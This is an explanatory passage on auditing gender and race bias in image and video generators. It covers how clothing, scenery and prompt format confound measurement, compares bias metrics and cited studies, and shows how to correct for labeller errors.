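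Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, also reject the idea of race as a single fixed trait, but they draw a more practical conclusion. They propose breaking race into elements and studying those that a researcher can vary. A passage from the news site Vox, which Wasow (2015) reposted in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, gives skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Clothing is not on that list, but the method applies to it too. One of their two designs exposes people to a racial cue and measures the response. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one element. For the hospital workers, this second design would compare the 10 women in white coats with the 40 in scrubs.

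Both papers support treating attire as part of what an audit studies, but they disagree about whether the parts of a category can be studied separately. Sen and Wasow would study one part at a time, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would expect the meaning of the category to change when a researcher alters its parts. Weinberger separately objects that Sen and Wasow give no basis for deciding what counts as part of race. In Weinberger's view, a name on a résumé signals race but is not part of it.

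### Measuring the clothes directly

A third approach avoids much of this argument by making clothing the outcome. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models*, prompted three generators with "a man" or "a woman" in 16 everyday contexts, such as riding a bike or sitting at a table. Annotators then looked for 15 items, including boots, dresses, suits and ties. For each item, the gap is its frequency in the images of women minus its frequency in the images of men. The overall score, called GEP for gender presentation differences, is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs:

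$$\text{GEP}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lvert f_{\text{women},j}-f_{\text{men},j}\rvert$$

If white coats were the only item on the list, the hospital workers would score |0.2 − 0.8| = 0.6. If the auditor added stethoscopes and half of each group wore one, the score would drop to 0.3, although the images hadn't changed. Scores are therefore comparable only when auditors use the same list of items.

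In GEP, "women" means the images whose prompt mentioned a woman, so nobody has to judge the gender of the people in them. This avoids a major source of error, but also means that GEP cannot show who appears by default. Zhang and colleagues use the word "difference" instead of "bias" because they don't assume that men and women should wear the same things and had no data on what people really wear.

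The three generators date from 2022, so their scores are now useful mainly for showing how the measure behaves. When the prompt mentioned no clothes, CogView2 scored 0.02, DALL-E 2 scored 0.05 and Stable Diffusion scored 0.07. When the prompt named an item ("a man in boots"), CogView2 had the highest score, 0.18, while the other two scored 0.12 and 0.14. CogView2's low score in the first test was partly due to poor image quality, because annotators could make out few clothes of any kind. DALL-E 2 produced a dress in 99% of images when asked for a woman in a dress, but in only 11% when asked for a man in one.

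Small GEP scores should also be read with caution, because the score ignores the sign of each gap, so random errors cannot cancel. The test without clothes in the prompt had 80 images per gender for each generator. If an item's true rate were 10% in images of both genders, chance alone would produce an average gap of almost 0.04, which is as large as some of the scores. Gaps for single items can be more informative. For example, Stable Diffusion's rate of showing suits was 16 percentage points higher for men than for women, which is hard to attribute to chance.

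Measuring clothes automatically can create the reverse problem, in which gender affects the clothing score. When Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to detect jeans, its scores differed by 0.013 between women and men who were all wearing jeans, and by only 0.040 between images with and without jeans. They trained small classifiers to recognise each item, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

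They also used the measure to test whether Stable Diffusion treats male as the default. They generated 20 images each for "a lawyer", "a female lawyer" and "a male lawyer", and compared how often suits, shirts, ties and glasses appeared. The female lawyers differed from the lawyers with no stated gender by 0.35, and the male lawyers differed from them by 0.13. If each item appeared in half the images, two batches of 20 from the same prompt would also differ by about 0.13 on average. The male lawyers may therefore have worn the same things as the lawyers with no stated gender, but the female lawyers clearly did not.

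### Choosing what to control

All these researchers could accept every number in the hospital example: half the workers are women, the gap in coats is 60 points, and the doctor score differs by 0.04 overall and 0.01 in identical clothes. They would disagree about which numbers describe gender bias, because that depends on whether clothing counts as part of gender.

Mossé and colleagues suggest making this boundary explicit. In their framework, race or gender is a summary of more detailed features, in the way that "red" covers both crimson and scarlet. The researcher lists the features that make up the category, and changing the category means changing some of those features. Others can then dispute the list. This approach keeps the causal method that Weinberger defends while accepting that social categories have parts. Researchers still need social and moral judgment to decide which features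 belong on the list.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) give a similar instruction for experiments on perceived race in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*. Features that are part of what people perceive as race should vary between the groups, and other features should stay the same. A researcher may still hold part of the category fixed for a moral reason, for example because a certain kind of unequal treatment doesn't count as discrimination, but has to state that reason instead of hiding it by presenting the choice as a purely technical correction.

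Someone planning an audit can settle most cases by asking whether the finding would still stand if clothing explained the whole gap. It would for a publisher who worries that textbook images make women look junior, since it hardly matters to readers whether the impression comes from a face or a coat. The publisher should therefore leave attire in the measurement. A researcher who claims that a model responds to faces would have to withdraw the claim if clothing explained the gap, and should hold attire fixed.

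Whether clothing is a confound can also depend on how it got into the picture. If every doctor wears a white coat because the prompt asked for a doctor, the coat is no evidence of how the generator treats men and women, and an audit of gender bias should normally cancel out its effect. But if the same prompt produces men in coats and women in scrubs, the difference is part of how the generator portrays gender, and the audit should normally keep it. Comparing men and women within one prompt, without matching them on clothes, cancels the effect of shared clothing and keeps the differences. The main exception is a study of how viewers or models respond to gender itself, which has to hold clothing fixed in both cases. Even that won't isolate the person completely, because gender cues appear throughout real photographs, not only in the clothes.

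## Writing prompts that separate the person from the outfit and the scene

The prompt is the easiest place to control clothing and scenery, because an auditor can add a few words and run the generator again. But added words rarely change only one thing. Adding "in a hospital" may put a bed and a white coat in the image and also change the mix of men and women. So for each kind of prompt, an auditor needs to know what it fixes, what it lets vary, and whether the extra words affect who appears.

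### Plain portraits

The simplest prompts describe little more than a face. Sun and colleagues used the phrase "the face of", which had made pictures more uniform in earlier work on image generators, and added "on a gray background" for the same reason. These phrases remove most of the scenery and props but leave whatever is visible in a close-up, such as collars, the shoulders of a coat, glasses, hair and lighting.

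It also leaves make-up uncontrolled. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, notes that the women in its images often wore blush or other warm-toned make-up. An auditor who measured skin tone from these faces would partly be measuring the make-up.

Even the word for an unspecified person can affect the results. In the same study, Gemini produced mostly women for the prompts "someone" and "a person", and the people in those images had darker skin on average than those in its images for other neutral prompts. Girrbach and colleagues had found no significant skew when they swapped "a person" for "an individual", "someone", "a friend" or "a colleague" in five open generators. Since generators differ on this, spreading the images over several wordings is safer than relying on one.

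Sun and colleagues also tried prompts containing the word "working", and the resulting videos were more strongly associated with men. They don't report the size of the change or how many men appeared. Sora may have drawn more men, or it may have drawn the same mix of people but added work clothes and tools that made the videos look more like its videos of men. Counting the men and women in the videos made with and without the word would have shown whether Sora drew more men.

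Few real users ask for a face on a grey background, so the researchers used more detailed prompts to make 30 more videos, five for each of four jobs and two awards. The videos showed people doing things like shelving a library book or eating lunch. Three annotators recorded each person's perceived gender and race. For the jobs and awards that the original test had linked to European Americans, the race labels matched that result in over 90% of videos. The gender labels also matched the expected direction.

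This is some evidence that Sora generates similar people in plain and busy scenes. It doesn't show whether the embedding score works in busy scenes, because the check compared people's labels for the busy videos with scores from the plain ones. The check also left out doctors, engineers and software developers, the three jobs whose scores had failed to reflect the number of men. It used only five videos per job, so even if all five airline pilots were men, Sora's long-run rate of male pilots could be anywhere above about 57%.

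### Moving the same job to another scene

A much larger study tests whether clothes and gender follow the job or the surroundings, though only in still images. Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *ContextBias*, took 92 jobs from the US occupational classification and wrote prompts for three conditions:

- No context: "a photo of a doctor".
- Related context: the doctor is in a clinic, for example, or doing something medical there.
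- Unrelated context: the doctor is somewhere like a supermarket or a park, doing something that has nothing to do with medicine.

Rewording the prompts and substituting other places and activities brought the total to 18 prompts per job, or 1,656 across all jobs. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of four models (FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image), which gave 66,240 images. A vision-language model, GPT-5-mini, then described every image under 30 headings, including gender, garments, objects and framing. Its descriptions agreed well with those of three human annotators on a sample of 1,200 images (Cohen's kappa of 0.82).

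The first of their two measures, bias intensity, captures how far the labels under one heading concentrate on a few values:

$$\text{BI}=1-\frac{H(p)}{\log k}$$

*H*(*p*) is the Shannon entropy of the labels, which is higher when they are more evenly spread, and *k* is the number of possible labels. BI is 0 if all labels are equally common and 1 if only one appears. With two labels, a 90–10 split gives a BI of 0.53.

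The second measure, the context consistency score, follows a single label, such as "coat" for doctors:

$$\text{CCS}=\frac{\text{prevalence}}{1+\Delta}$$

Prevalence is the label's overall percentage, and Δ is the gap in percentage points between the conditions where it is most and least common. Even a small gap lowers the score sharply. In FLUX.1, 98% of dancers are women, with a gap of 4 points, so the score is about 20. In Qwen-Image, 50% of pharmacists wear coats, with no gap, so the score is 50. The raw percentages and gaps are easier to interpret than the score, which rates the coats as far more consistent than the dancers' gender even though nearly all the dancers are women.

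| Job and label | Prevalence in the four generators | Largest gap between conditions in any generator |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, female | 99% | 5.0 points |
| Mechanic, male | 94–100% | 8.0 points |
| Pharmacist, coat | 31–50% | 4.7 points |
| Doctor, coat | 31–50% | 12.3 points |
| Baker, apron | 31–33% | 4.4 points |
| Welder, gloves | 29–32% | 2.6 points |

Gender hardly changed with the setting. A nurse in a park was still almost always a woman.

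The figures for coats, aprons and gloves may be close to the maximum possible, even though they look low. Kolli and colleagues define prevalence as a share of images, but in their fuller results, even plain shirts on farmers, politicians and bartenders reach only about a third in three of the generators and half in Qwen-Image. This would make sense if the figures were instead shares of all the garments or objects listed. If GPT-5-mini listed three garments per doctor, a coat in every image would come out as 33%. The gender figures would not have this problem, because each person gets only one gender label.

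If this reading is right, the gloves and aprons were almost always there, whatever the scene. The prevalence of doctors' coats varied more, by 12 points in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 8 in FLUX.1, which is a lot if the maximum is about 33. Both gaps exceed the 5 points that Kolli and colleagues allow for a stable label.

It is also unclear whether showing a doctor in a white coat in a park is a mistake. The prompt still asks for a doctor, and outside a hospital the coat may be the only way to show that someone is one. This doesn't justify a generator that keeps making mechanics male, since a woman can look just as much like a mechanic.

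Kolli and colleagues' overall results seem to conflict. Average bias intensity rose from 0.452 with no context to 0.499 in unrelated contexts when they pooled the labels for all 92 jobs, but fell from 0.724 to 0.694 when they calculated it for each job separately and then averaged the scores.

An invented example with two jobs and three garments shows how adding a scene can lower bias intensity within each job but raise it when the jobs are pooled. With no context, every doctor wears a coat and every farmer wears overalls. In a park, 80% of each group wear T-shirts and the other 20% keep their work clothes. Clothing within each job is now more varied, so bias intensity per job falls from 1 to 0.54. But the two jobs also look more alike. The pooled labels change from half coats and half overalls to 80% T-shirts, so pooled bias intensity rises from 0.37 to 0.42.

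The pooled figure can therefore rise while the stereotype of each job weakens. Kolli and colleagues conclude that unrelated scenes pull different jobs towards a shared default, without making the images of any one job more uniform. The small fall per job doesn't prove that stereotypes survived either, because bias intensity doesn't depend on which label is common. It would stay the same if every doctor wore a T-shirt instead of a coat.

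Evidence that associations persist has to come from individual labels, and the researchers illustrated it with a few examples chosen from 96,310 labels. These prove that some associations persist, but not how many do. The researchers also found that 93.3% of job–label pairs did not change significantly when the prompt's wording, place or activity changed, but this doesn't show that most associations persist. The average label appeared in only about 1.2% of the images without context, and each prompt had ten images per generator, so a label that rare would almost never change enough to be significant.

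### Fixed activities for video

Another way to control the scene is to describe the same event every time and change only the person. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this for video with a framework called VideoBiasEval. Its template is "A/An [actor] is [verb]-ing [context]", and a typical prompt describes a person baking cookies in a cozy, warmly lit kitchen. The framework has one such prompt for each of 42 verbs, with "a person" as the actor. Replacing "a person" with a person from each of seven ethnic groups adds 294 prompts.

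The researchers ran each prompt ten times on four open video generators from 2023 and 2024. They took 16 frames from each video and asked three vision-language models for the perceived gender and ethnicity in every frame. Each model's label for a video was the majority vote over its frames, and the researchers combined the three models' labels. The resulting labels correlated with human judgments at 0.89 for gender and 0.73 for ethnicity on 400 videos.

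The 16 frames were also used to check whether a person's perceived gender or ethnicity changes during a video, which can't be done with a single frame. The check calculates the share of frames that agree with the video's final label.

When the prompts named an ethnicity but no gender, all four generators produced mostly men. VideoCrafter-2's average gender score (men minus women, divided by the total) was 0.76, which means about 88% men. A version of the same generator tuned to match human preferences scored 0.83, or about 92% men. When the prompts said only "a person", about 91% of the people in videos from another generator, ModelScope, appeared White.

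When prompts vary the actor but keep the activity and scene the same, differences between groups cannot come from the prompt giving one group a more masculine activity. For example, "an Indian person" and "a White person" both bake the same cookies in the same kitchen. This design is less useful for comparing activities, because each activity comes with its own scene. If women appear more often in the baking videos than in the driving videos, the cause may be the baking or the cozy kitchen. To separate these two causes, an auditor would also need videos of people baking somewhere else, such as a factory, and doing something else in the kitchen.

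If a prompt doesn't specify clothing, the clothes can change along with the person. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, asked two image generators, DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for people of 206 nationalities doing five everyday activities. In 28.4% of the images, people wore traditional attire, some of it impractical for the activity. An auditor who changes only "Indian" to "White" in a prompt may also be changing the clothes, and the models that label the images may rely on those clothes.

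Alsudais also found that the prompt an auditor types may not be the one the generator uses. One of the two systems rewrote prompts automatically and often added the word "traditional". It added the word for 50.3% of the images with traditional attire and 16.6% of the others. Some of the image generator's apparent bias may come from this rewriting step. Where a system shows its revised prompts, auditors should save them with the images.

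### Photos, storyboards and comics

The format an auditor asks for can also change the result. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used prompts that describe two people but leave open which one has a certain trait. In one, a design agency interviews a 50-year-old and a 22-year-old and hires the one who seems to have more new ideas. An image counted as biased if it implied the stereotypical answer (here, the 22-year-old), counter-biased if it implied the opposite, and neutral if it implied neither.

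The study used 70 prompts in English and 70 in Korean, and requested each as a realistic photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic. For GPT-Image-2 in English, the share of biased outputs was 0.18 for photos, 0.29 for storyboards and 0.40 for comics. Three other commercial generators showed a similar rise. Two older open generators stayed close to zero, mostly because they failed to follow the prompts.

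Park and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that narrative formats amplify stereotypes. But neutral images also became much rarer, falling from 68% of GPT-Image-2's English photos to 16% of its comics. The rest are counter-biased images, and their share rose even more than the biased share:

| GPT-Image-2, English prompts | Biased | Counter-biased | Neutral | Biased share of the non-neutral images |
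|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 18% | 15% | 68% | 55% |
| Storyboard | 29% | 36% | 35% | 44% |
| Comic | 40% | 43% | 16% | 48% |

A comic has to tell a story, so it usually has to show who was hired. When GPT-Image-2's images did show this, the answer was stereotypical slightly less often in comics than in photos. The same is true of all four commercial generators in both languages. Readers of the comics would still see more stereotypes than viewers of the photos, so the researchers' figures matter for anyone publishing such images, but they don't show that the generators are more prone to stereotypes in comics.

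These numbers are only indirect evidence for an audit of gender or race, because the prompts also covered age, disability, religion, physical appearance and income. But the lesson about format probably still applies. An auditor who compares one generator's photos with another's illustrations could mistake a difference in format for a difference in bias.

Clothing stereotypes appeared in every format. In both photos and comics, the generators tended to show the creative person in colourful or casual clothes. In a small test of 24 videos from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, truck drivers wore rumpled checked shirts and baseball caps, while optometrists wore white suits and glasses.

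### Naming the outfit

A plain background and a fixed activity both leave clothing free to vary, so a prompt can specify the clothing too. *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias* (2025) describes a prompt that gives each person a job, "pure white clothes" and a grey background, with people from six racial groups and two genders. This fixes the colour of the clothes but not their cut, so a white blouse and a white suit would both satisfy it. The researchers also started most of the pictures from an existing image, which keeps more of the picture constant than words alone can.

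Prompts that specify clothing can still confuse the effect of the person with that of the outfit if each group wears different clothes. *GeoBiaset* (2026), a benchmark for models that guess where a picture was taken, draws clothes from separate lists for each racial group. The list for Black men includes dashikis and kente cloth shirts, and the one for White men includes flannel shirts and tuxedos. Its prompts also describe the clothes as "masculine" or "feminine". This gives each group recognisable clothing, but if a model treats two pictures differently, nobody can tell whether it responded to the person or to the clothes. A matched comparison needs the same garment on both people, such as a suit and tie for the Black and White men, which is already on both lists.

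Generators don't always produce the clothing a prompt asks for, either. Kolli and colleagues checked their labelling with prompts such as "a photo of a surgeon wearing gloves", and GPT-5-mini detected the named garment in about 85% to 88% of images, depending on the generator. Either the generator or the labeller could have caused a miss. The test was also easier than asking for, say, a surgeon in a football shirt, because the researchers picked features that the generators already tended to give people in each job.

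A generator may also follow clothing instructions more often for one gender than for the other. In Zhang and colleagues' study, DALL-E 2 seldom drew a man in a dress when the prompt asked for one. Discarding images with the wrong clothes can therefore skew the gender count. Suppose a generator draws 100 men and 100 women for "a doctor wearing a white coat" but puts the coat on only 95 of the men and 70 of the women. If the auditor keeps only the people in coats, the share of women drops from 50% to 42%. The auditor should report who appeared in the full set of images and how often each group got the right clothes.

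Naming an outfit can also change who appears. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) tested this most directly by adding accessories to prompts for jobs and measuring how far the results were from an even gender split. On its scale, 0 is balanced and higher numbers are more skewed. Adding a scarf to the prompt for an assistant raised the skew from below 0.6 to over 0.9. Adding a briefcase reduced the skew for jobs that the generator usually depicted with women, such as secretary.

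Changing only the colour of a hat also changed the skew. Black hats increased it for designers. Blue hats increased it for physicians, and the researchers think they may have suggested surgical caps. Green hats increased it for assistants but reduced it for farmers and guards.

An auditor who looks only at the average across jobs might miss these changes and conclude that naming an outfit is harmless. In the jobs that Li and colleagues tested, the average skew was 0.69 both with and without added accessories. But with accessories, the skew fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses and rose from 0.26 to 0.35 for assistants.

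Naming one item in a prompt can change other parts of the image. The prompt for an assistant in a pink hat often produced fields and trees, perhaps because people seldom wear pink hats in offices. When a prompt mentioned a briefcase, the person also wore a suit in some of the images. So an auditor who names one garment to hold clothing constant may also change the scenery and the rest of the outfit.

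All of Li and colleagues' results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, and newer generators might handle hats better. But Girrbach and colleagues found a similar effect in generators from 2024 when they asked for "a person and" an object. About 77% of the images showed women for prompts with jewellery, compared with about 21% for prompts with metal objects.

*Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) uses a program to look for prompts that produce mostly men or mostly women. For people with objects, the search for male-leaning prompts gave 54% men and 26% women, and the search for female-leaning ones gave 20% men and 70% women. These figures don't describe typical prompts, because the program was looking for extremes, but they show that leaving out gendered words does not make a prompt neutral.

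### A prompt grid for doctors

Since no single prompt separates the person, the outfit and the scene, an auditor can vary all three and compare the results. For doctors, the grid could combine these phrases:

- Person: "a person", "a doctor", "a male doctor" or "a female doctor".
- Outfit: nothing, "wearing a white coat" or "wearing a plain grey T-shirt".
- Scene: "on a plain grey background" or "in a park".

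That makes 24 prompts. With 200 images for each, the audit needs 4,800 images, which is manageable with most image generators but not with a video generator that someone has to operate by hand. The 200 could consist of 40 images for each of five wordings, the same split Girrbach and colleagues used.

The table gives invented results for the prompts that don't mention gender, all on a grey background. Each figure is the share of women.

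| | No outfit named | White coat | Grey T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a person" | 45% | 30% | 48% |
| "a doctor" | 15% | 14% | 32% |

The 15% figure, from the prompt that doesn't specify clothing, is the right measure of who this generator depicts as a doctor. An auditor who dressed everyone in T-shirts to remove the influence of white coats would report 32%, making the generator look much more balanced than it is in normal use.

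The row for "a person" shows the effect of clothing alone. Adding a white coat to that prompt lowers the share of women from 45% to 30%. Adding one to the prompt for a doctor makes almost no difference, probably because most of the doctors already wear one.

The grid also shows how much of the effect of the word "doctor" remains when the clothes are the same. When the prompt names no outfit, the share of women is 30 points lower for doctors than for people in general. When both groups wear white coats, or both wear T-shirts, the gap is 16 points. So this generator associates doctors with men even when clothing is held constant, but a good part of the gap depends on what they wear. The full 30-point gap is the relevant figure for an audit of who appears by default.

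With 200 images per prompt, the margin of error for the difference between 15% and 32% is about 8 points, so that difference is clear. The difference between 15% and 14% could easily be chance. Comparing two gaps, such as 30 points and 16 points, involves four shares, which raises the margin to about 12 points, so a firm answer needs more images. These margins assume the images are independent, so the real uncertainty is larger if the five wordings give different results.

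The prompts for male and female doctors serve other purposes. Without a named outfit, they show how the generator dresses each group. It might, for example, put white coats on 90% of the men and 60% of the women. With a named outfit, they produce images of men and women in similar clothes, which the auditor can use to test how viewers or models respond to gender. These images can also serve as matched reference sets, like the male and female doctors in the Sora study. A prompt that names "a white coat" still leaves the collar, the buttons and whatever is underneath to the generator, so someone should check that these don't differ too much between the groups.

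The park images test whether the results depend on the plain background. If the share of women among doctors stays near 15%, the auditor has some reason to think the finding applies beyond studio portraits. If it rises to 35%, the count of garments may help explain why. For example, the doctors in the park may not be wearing white coats, in which case adding a white coat to the park prompt should bring the share back down. If it doesn't, the park itself is probably changing who appears.

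## Labelling perceived gender and race when clothes sway the labeller

For a grid like the one for doctors, a person or a model looks at each picture and decides whether it shows a woman, and the percentages are calculated from those labels. The labeller also sees the white coat. If the coat makes some women look like men, the count will be wrong for much the same reason that an embedding score can be wrong.

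### How clothes and colours change people's labels

The clearest evidence comes from *Looking the Part* (Freeman, Penner and colleagues, 2011), an experiment on human perception. The researchers turned each of 16 computer-generated faces into a series of 13 steps, from clearly White to clearly Black, and added either business clothes or a janitor's clothes below the face. Thirty-four students then sorted the faces into White and Black as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers swapped the clothes between students, so differences between the 16 faces could not explain the results.

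Students were more likely to call a face Black when it came with a janitor's clothes than with business clothes. The logistic regression coefficient was 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.26 in a second with 21 students, which correspond to odds ratios of about 1.2 and 1.3. If students call a face Black half the time when it comes with business clothes, a janitor's clothes would raise that to about 54% or 56%. Labellers could therefore count more of the janitors as Black even if a generator drew the same ambiguous faces for janitors and executives.

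The clothes had the most effect on faces in the middle of the series. That would happen even if they influenced every judgement equally, because few answers would change for a face that nearly everyone calls White. The clothes also had some influence when they didn't change the answer. In the second experiment, students answered by moving a mouse from the bottom of the screen to "White" or "Black" in the top corners. When an answer went against the stereotype, such as "White" for a face with a janitor's clothes, the cursor strayed further towards the other answer.

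Most of the students were White, and they had to choose quickly between only two answers. Annotators who can take their time and skip unclear cases may do better. Hester and Hehman point out that psychologists have mostly studied faces without bodies or clothes, so there is less evidence on how much a whole outfit affects people's labels.

Colour can also influence perceived gender. Chen, Nakamura and Watanabe (2023), in *Red biases sex categorization of human bodies*, showed Japanese students silhouettes with waists of different widths. A red silhouette needed a wider waist than a grey or green one before students called it male as often as female (a waist-to-hip ratio of 0.69 instead of 0.66). A grey silhouette on a red background needed a narrower waist (0.67 instead of 0.69). A red dress and a red wall may therefore push the label in opposite directions, so an auditor can't make one fixed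 allowance for red. The shifts were small and the silhouettes had no faces, so the effect matters mainly for people who are far away or facing away from the camera.

Cropping an image tightly to the face may remove the influence of a uniform, but it may also lower the count of women. *Caring or daring?* (Walker and Wänke, 2017) cites earlier studies in which people tended to mistake women for men when they couldn't see a hairstyle, jewellery or clothing. Hairstyle was the most useful of these cues.

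### What automatic labellers get wrong

In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested seven automatic gender detectors on 6,000 images from three open generators. Two people had labelled all the images by hand. They could not determine a gender in about 12% of them, because the image showed several people, nobody, or someone without a visible face.

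Some detectors also skip images, so the table shows how many of the clear images each one labelled and how accurate its labels were.

| Detector | Clear images kept | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19% | 99.7% | 94% |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 66% | 96% | 37% |
| BLIP-2 | 64% | 99% | 88% |
| FairFace | 98% | 99% | 88% |
| MiVOLO | 99% | 99% | 81% |
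| Face++ | 98% | 98% | 77% |

Every detector made more mistakes on women than on men. Given equal numbers of men and women, Face++ would label about 61% of them as men.

Even an accurate labeller can give a misleading count. CLIP-Prob skips any image for which CLIP's confidence in the gender is below 90%. It was the most accurate of the seven on the images it kept, but it discarded four-fifths of the clear images, which changed how the generators ranked. Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 was the least biased of the three generators by the hand labels but the second most biased by CLIP-Prob.

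Lyu and colleagues didn't compare outfits, so their results can't show how many of the mistakes were due to clothing. Older research on face classifiers suggests that styling plays a part:

- *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) examined 33 dark-skinned women whom the Watson classifier had labelled as men. Of these, 29 had short hair, compared with 72% of all the dark-skinned women in the photographs. Hair was not the whole explanation, because accuracy also differed between groups for a classifier that had no information about hair.
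- *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) used synthetic faces matched on other features. Shorter hair led to more mistakes on women but made almost no difference for men.
- *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (2021) edited individual faces and found signs that FairFace relies mainly on hairstyle and facial hair. This is only a handful of examples, but FairFace was one of the better detectors in Lyu and colleagues' test.

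More direct evidence about work clothes and scenery comes from pictures that don't show the person's gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated more than 800 images of faceless or obscured workers in 15 jobs. They had a human annotator remove any with visible signs of gender, then asked four open vision-language models to guess whether each remaining worker was male or female.

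All four models labelled every firefighter and 88% to 97% of hairdressers male, but they labelled 42% to 67% of nurses and 60% to 88% of make-up artists female. Since the workers had no visible gender, these differences probably come from the clothes, tools and surroundings that go with each job, though the generator may also have given nurses a slightly more feminine build that the annotator missed. When the researchers changed nurses' scrubs from blue to pink, the female association in one model's internal representations more than doubled. This doesn't show how often the label itself would change.

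The models' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked them to describe what the person was doing, without asking for a gender, three of the four almost always used neutral words. Forcing a model to guess a gender replaces missing information with a stereotype. For example, a generator might draw 44 male hairdressers, 44 female ones and 12 whose gender nobody can tell. A model that guesses "male" for 11 of those 12 would report 55 men, although the recognisable hairdressers are evenly split.

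Models label gender much more accurately when the picture shows one clearly visible person. *GABInsight* (Abdollahi, Ghaznavi and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models on about 5,500 images made by DALL-E 3. For each image, a model had to choose between two captions, such as "a man repairing something" and "a woman repairing something". With only one person present, the models were usually right, even if the activity didn't fit the stereotype. But when a woman was doing the repairs and a man was also in the scene, they often chose the caption with the man. Across all activities, adding a bystander of the expected gender lowered average accuracy by about 33%. Some of that drop occurs because the model has to work out which of the two people is doing the activity, and the researchers attribute a drop of about 13% to the stereotype. Cropping the image to one person before labelling, as Girrbach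 and colleagues did, should avoid most of this problem.

Labels for race can be much worse. Atabuzzaman and Thomas (2026), in *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models*, tested six models of a newer type that builds an answer by filling in masked words instead of writing from left to right. On real photographs, accuracy for some racial groups was close to zero. Gender errors also ran in opposite directions depending on the model family, so switching labellers could turn a measured lean towards men into one towards women.

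### Grouping images without labelling people

Some researchers compare embeddings instead of labelling each person. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) describes how Luccioni and colleagues sorted images into 24 clusters that combined gender and ethnicity, then reported the share of images in each. *FairT2I* (2025) compares each new image with 1,620 reference images and assigns it the category of those it most resembles. The reference images come from prompts for "a portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work".

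As in the Sora test, clothing in the reference images can affect the result. If one group's images contain more suits, a new image of someone in a suit may be assigned to that group.

Clustering without reference images has a similar weakness. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that CLIP embeddings of generated faces split into two clusters that mostly match gender. The researchers attribute this to clusters tending to follow whichever attributes vary most. That may well be gender in close-ups of faces, but in full-length pictures of hospital workers, the clusters could separate white coats from scrubs instead.

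Clustering is more useful for finding patterns that nobody thought to count. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) presents a system that generates its own ways of grouping pictures of people at work. The direction of bias it identified matched human judgments 72.3% of the time. That is accurate enough to suggest what an auditor should look at, but not to produce a final count of women and men.

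### Correcting the count

If an auditor knows how often a labeller makes each kind of mistake, simple algebra can correct the total. Let *p* be the true share of women in a set of images and *r* the share that the labeller reports. The labeller is right about a fraction *w* of the women and *m* of the men. The reported women are the women it labelled correctly plus the men it mislabelled:

$$r=p\,w+(1-p)(1-m)$$

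Solving for *p* gives

$$p=\frac{r-(1-m)}{w-(1-m)}$$

Suppose a generator draws 100 nurses in scrubs, 60 women and 40 men. The labeller labels all the women correctly but mislabels a quarter of the men as women because of the scrubs, so it counts 60 + 10 = 70 women. With the 25% error rate for men, the formula gives (0.70 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.60, the true share of women.

But suppose the auditor measured the error rate on plain portraits, where the labeller mistakes only 5% of men for women. The formula then gives (0.70 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.68, which removes only about 2 of the 10 extra percentage points. To correct the count properly, auditors have to measure error rates on people wearing the clothes that appear in the audit.

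Labelling errors caused by clothing can also create false differences between jobs. Suppose the generator draws 60 female and 40 male executives, the same mix as for nurses, and the labeller mistakes a quarter of the female executives for men because they wear suits. The measured share of women is then 45% among executives and 70% among nurses, and the whole 25-point gap comes from the labelling.

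*On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung, 2023) developed this correction for generated images and showed that it can work well. People labelled 64.2% of about 9,000 faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator that takes no prompt, as women. An automatic classifier with an average accuracy of about 97% labelled only 61.0% as women, and the correction raised that estimate to 63.8%.

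Even a very accurate classifier can noticeably overstate a small group's share of the images, because it mislabels some members of the large group as belonging to the small one. When Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", women made up 18.6% of the images. CLIP labelled 97.5% of men correctly, but there were so many men that mislabelling the other 2.5% as women raised the reported share of women to 20.3%. Correcting for the classifier's errors brought the estimate down to 18.7%.

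Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's error rates on real portraits of celebrities, and these rates carried over well to the generated images because those were also portraits. Their results don't show that the rates would carry over to images of nurses in scrubs or builders in helmets. Error rates can also vary between generators. When Park and colleagues used Gemini-3.5-Flash to judge whether images were stereotyped, it agreed with human annotators 92.7% of the time for open generators but only 69.5% for proprietary ones. They think images from the open generators were easier to judge because they tended to be neutral. Judging stereotypes is harder than labelling gender, but an auditor who compares two generators should still check the labeller's accuracy on images from both.

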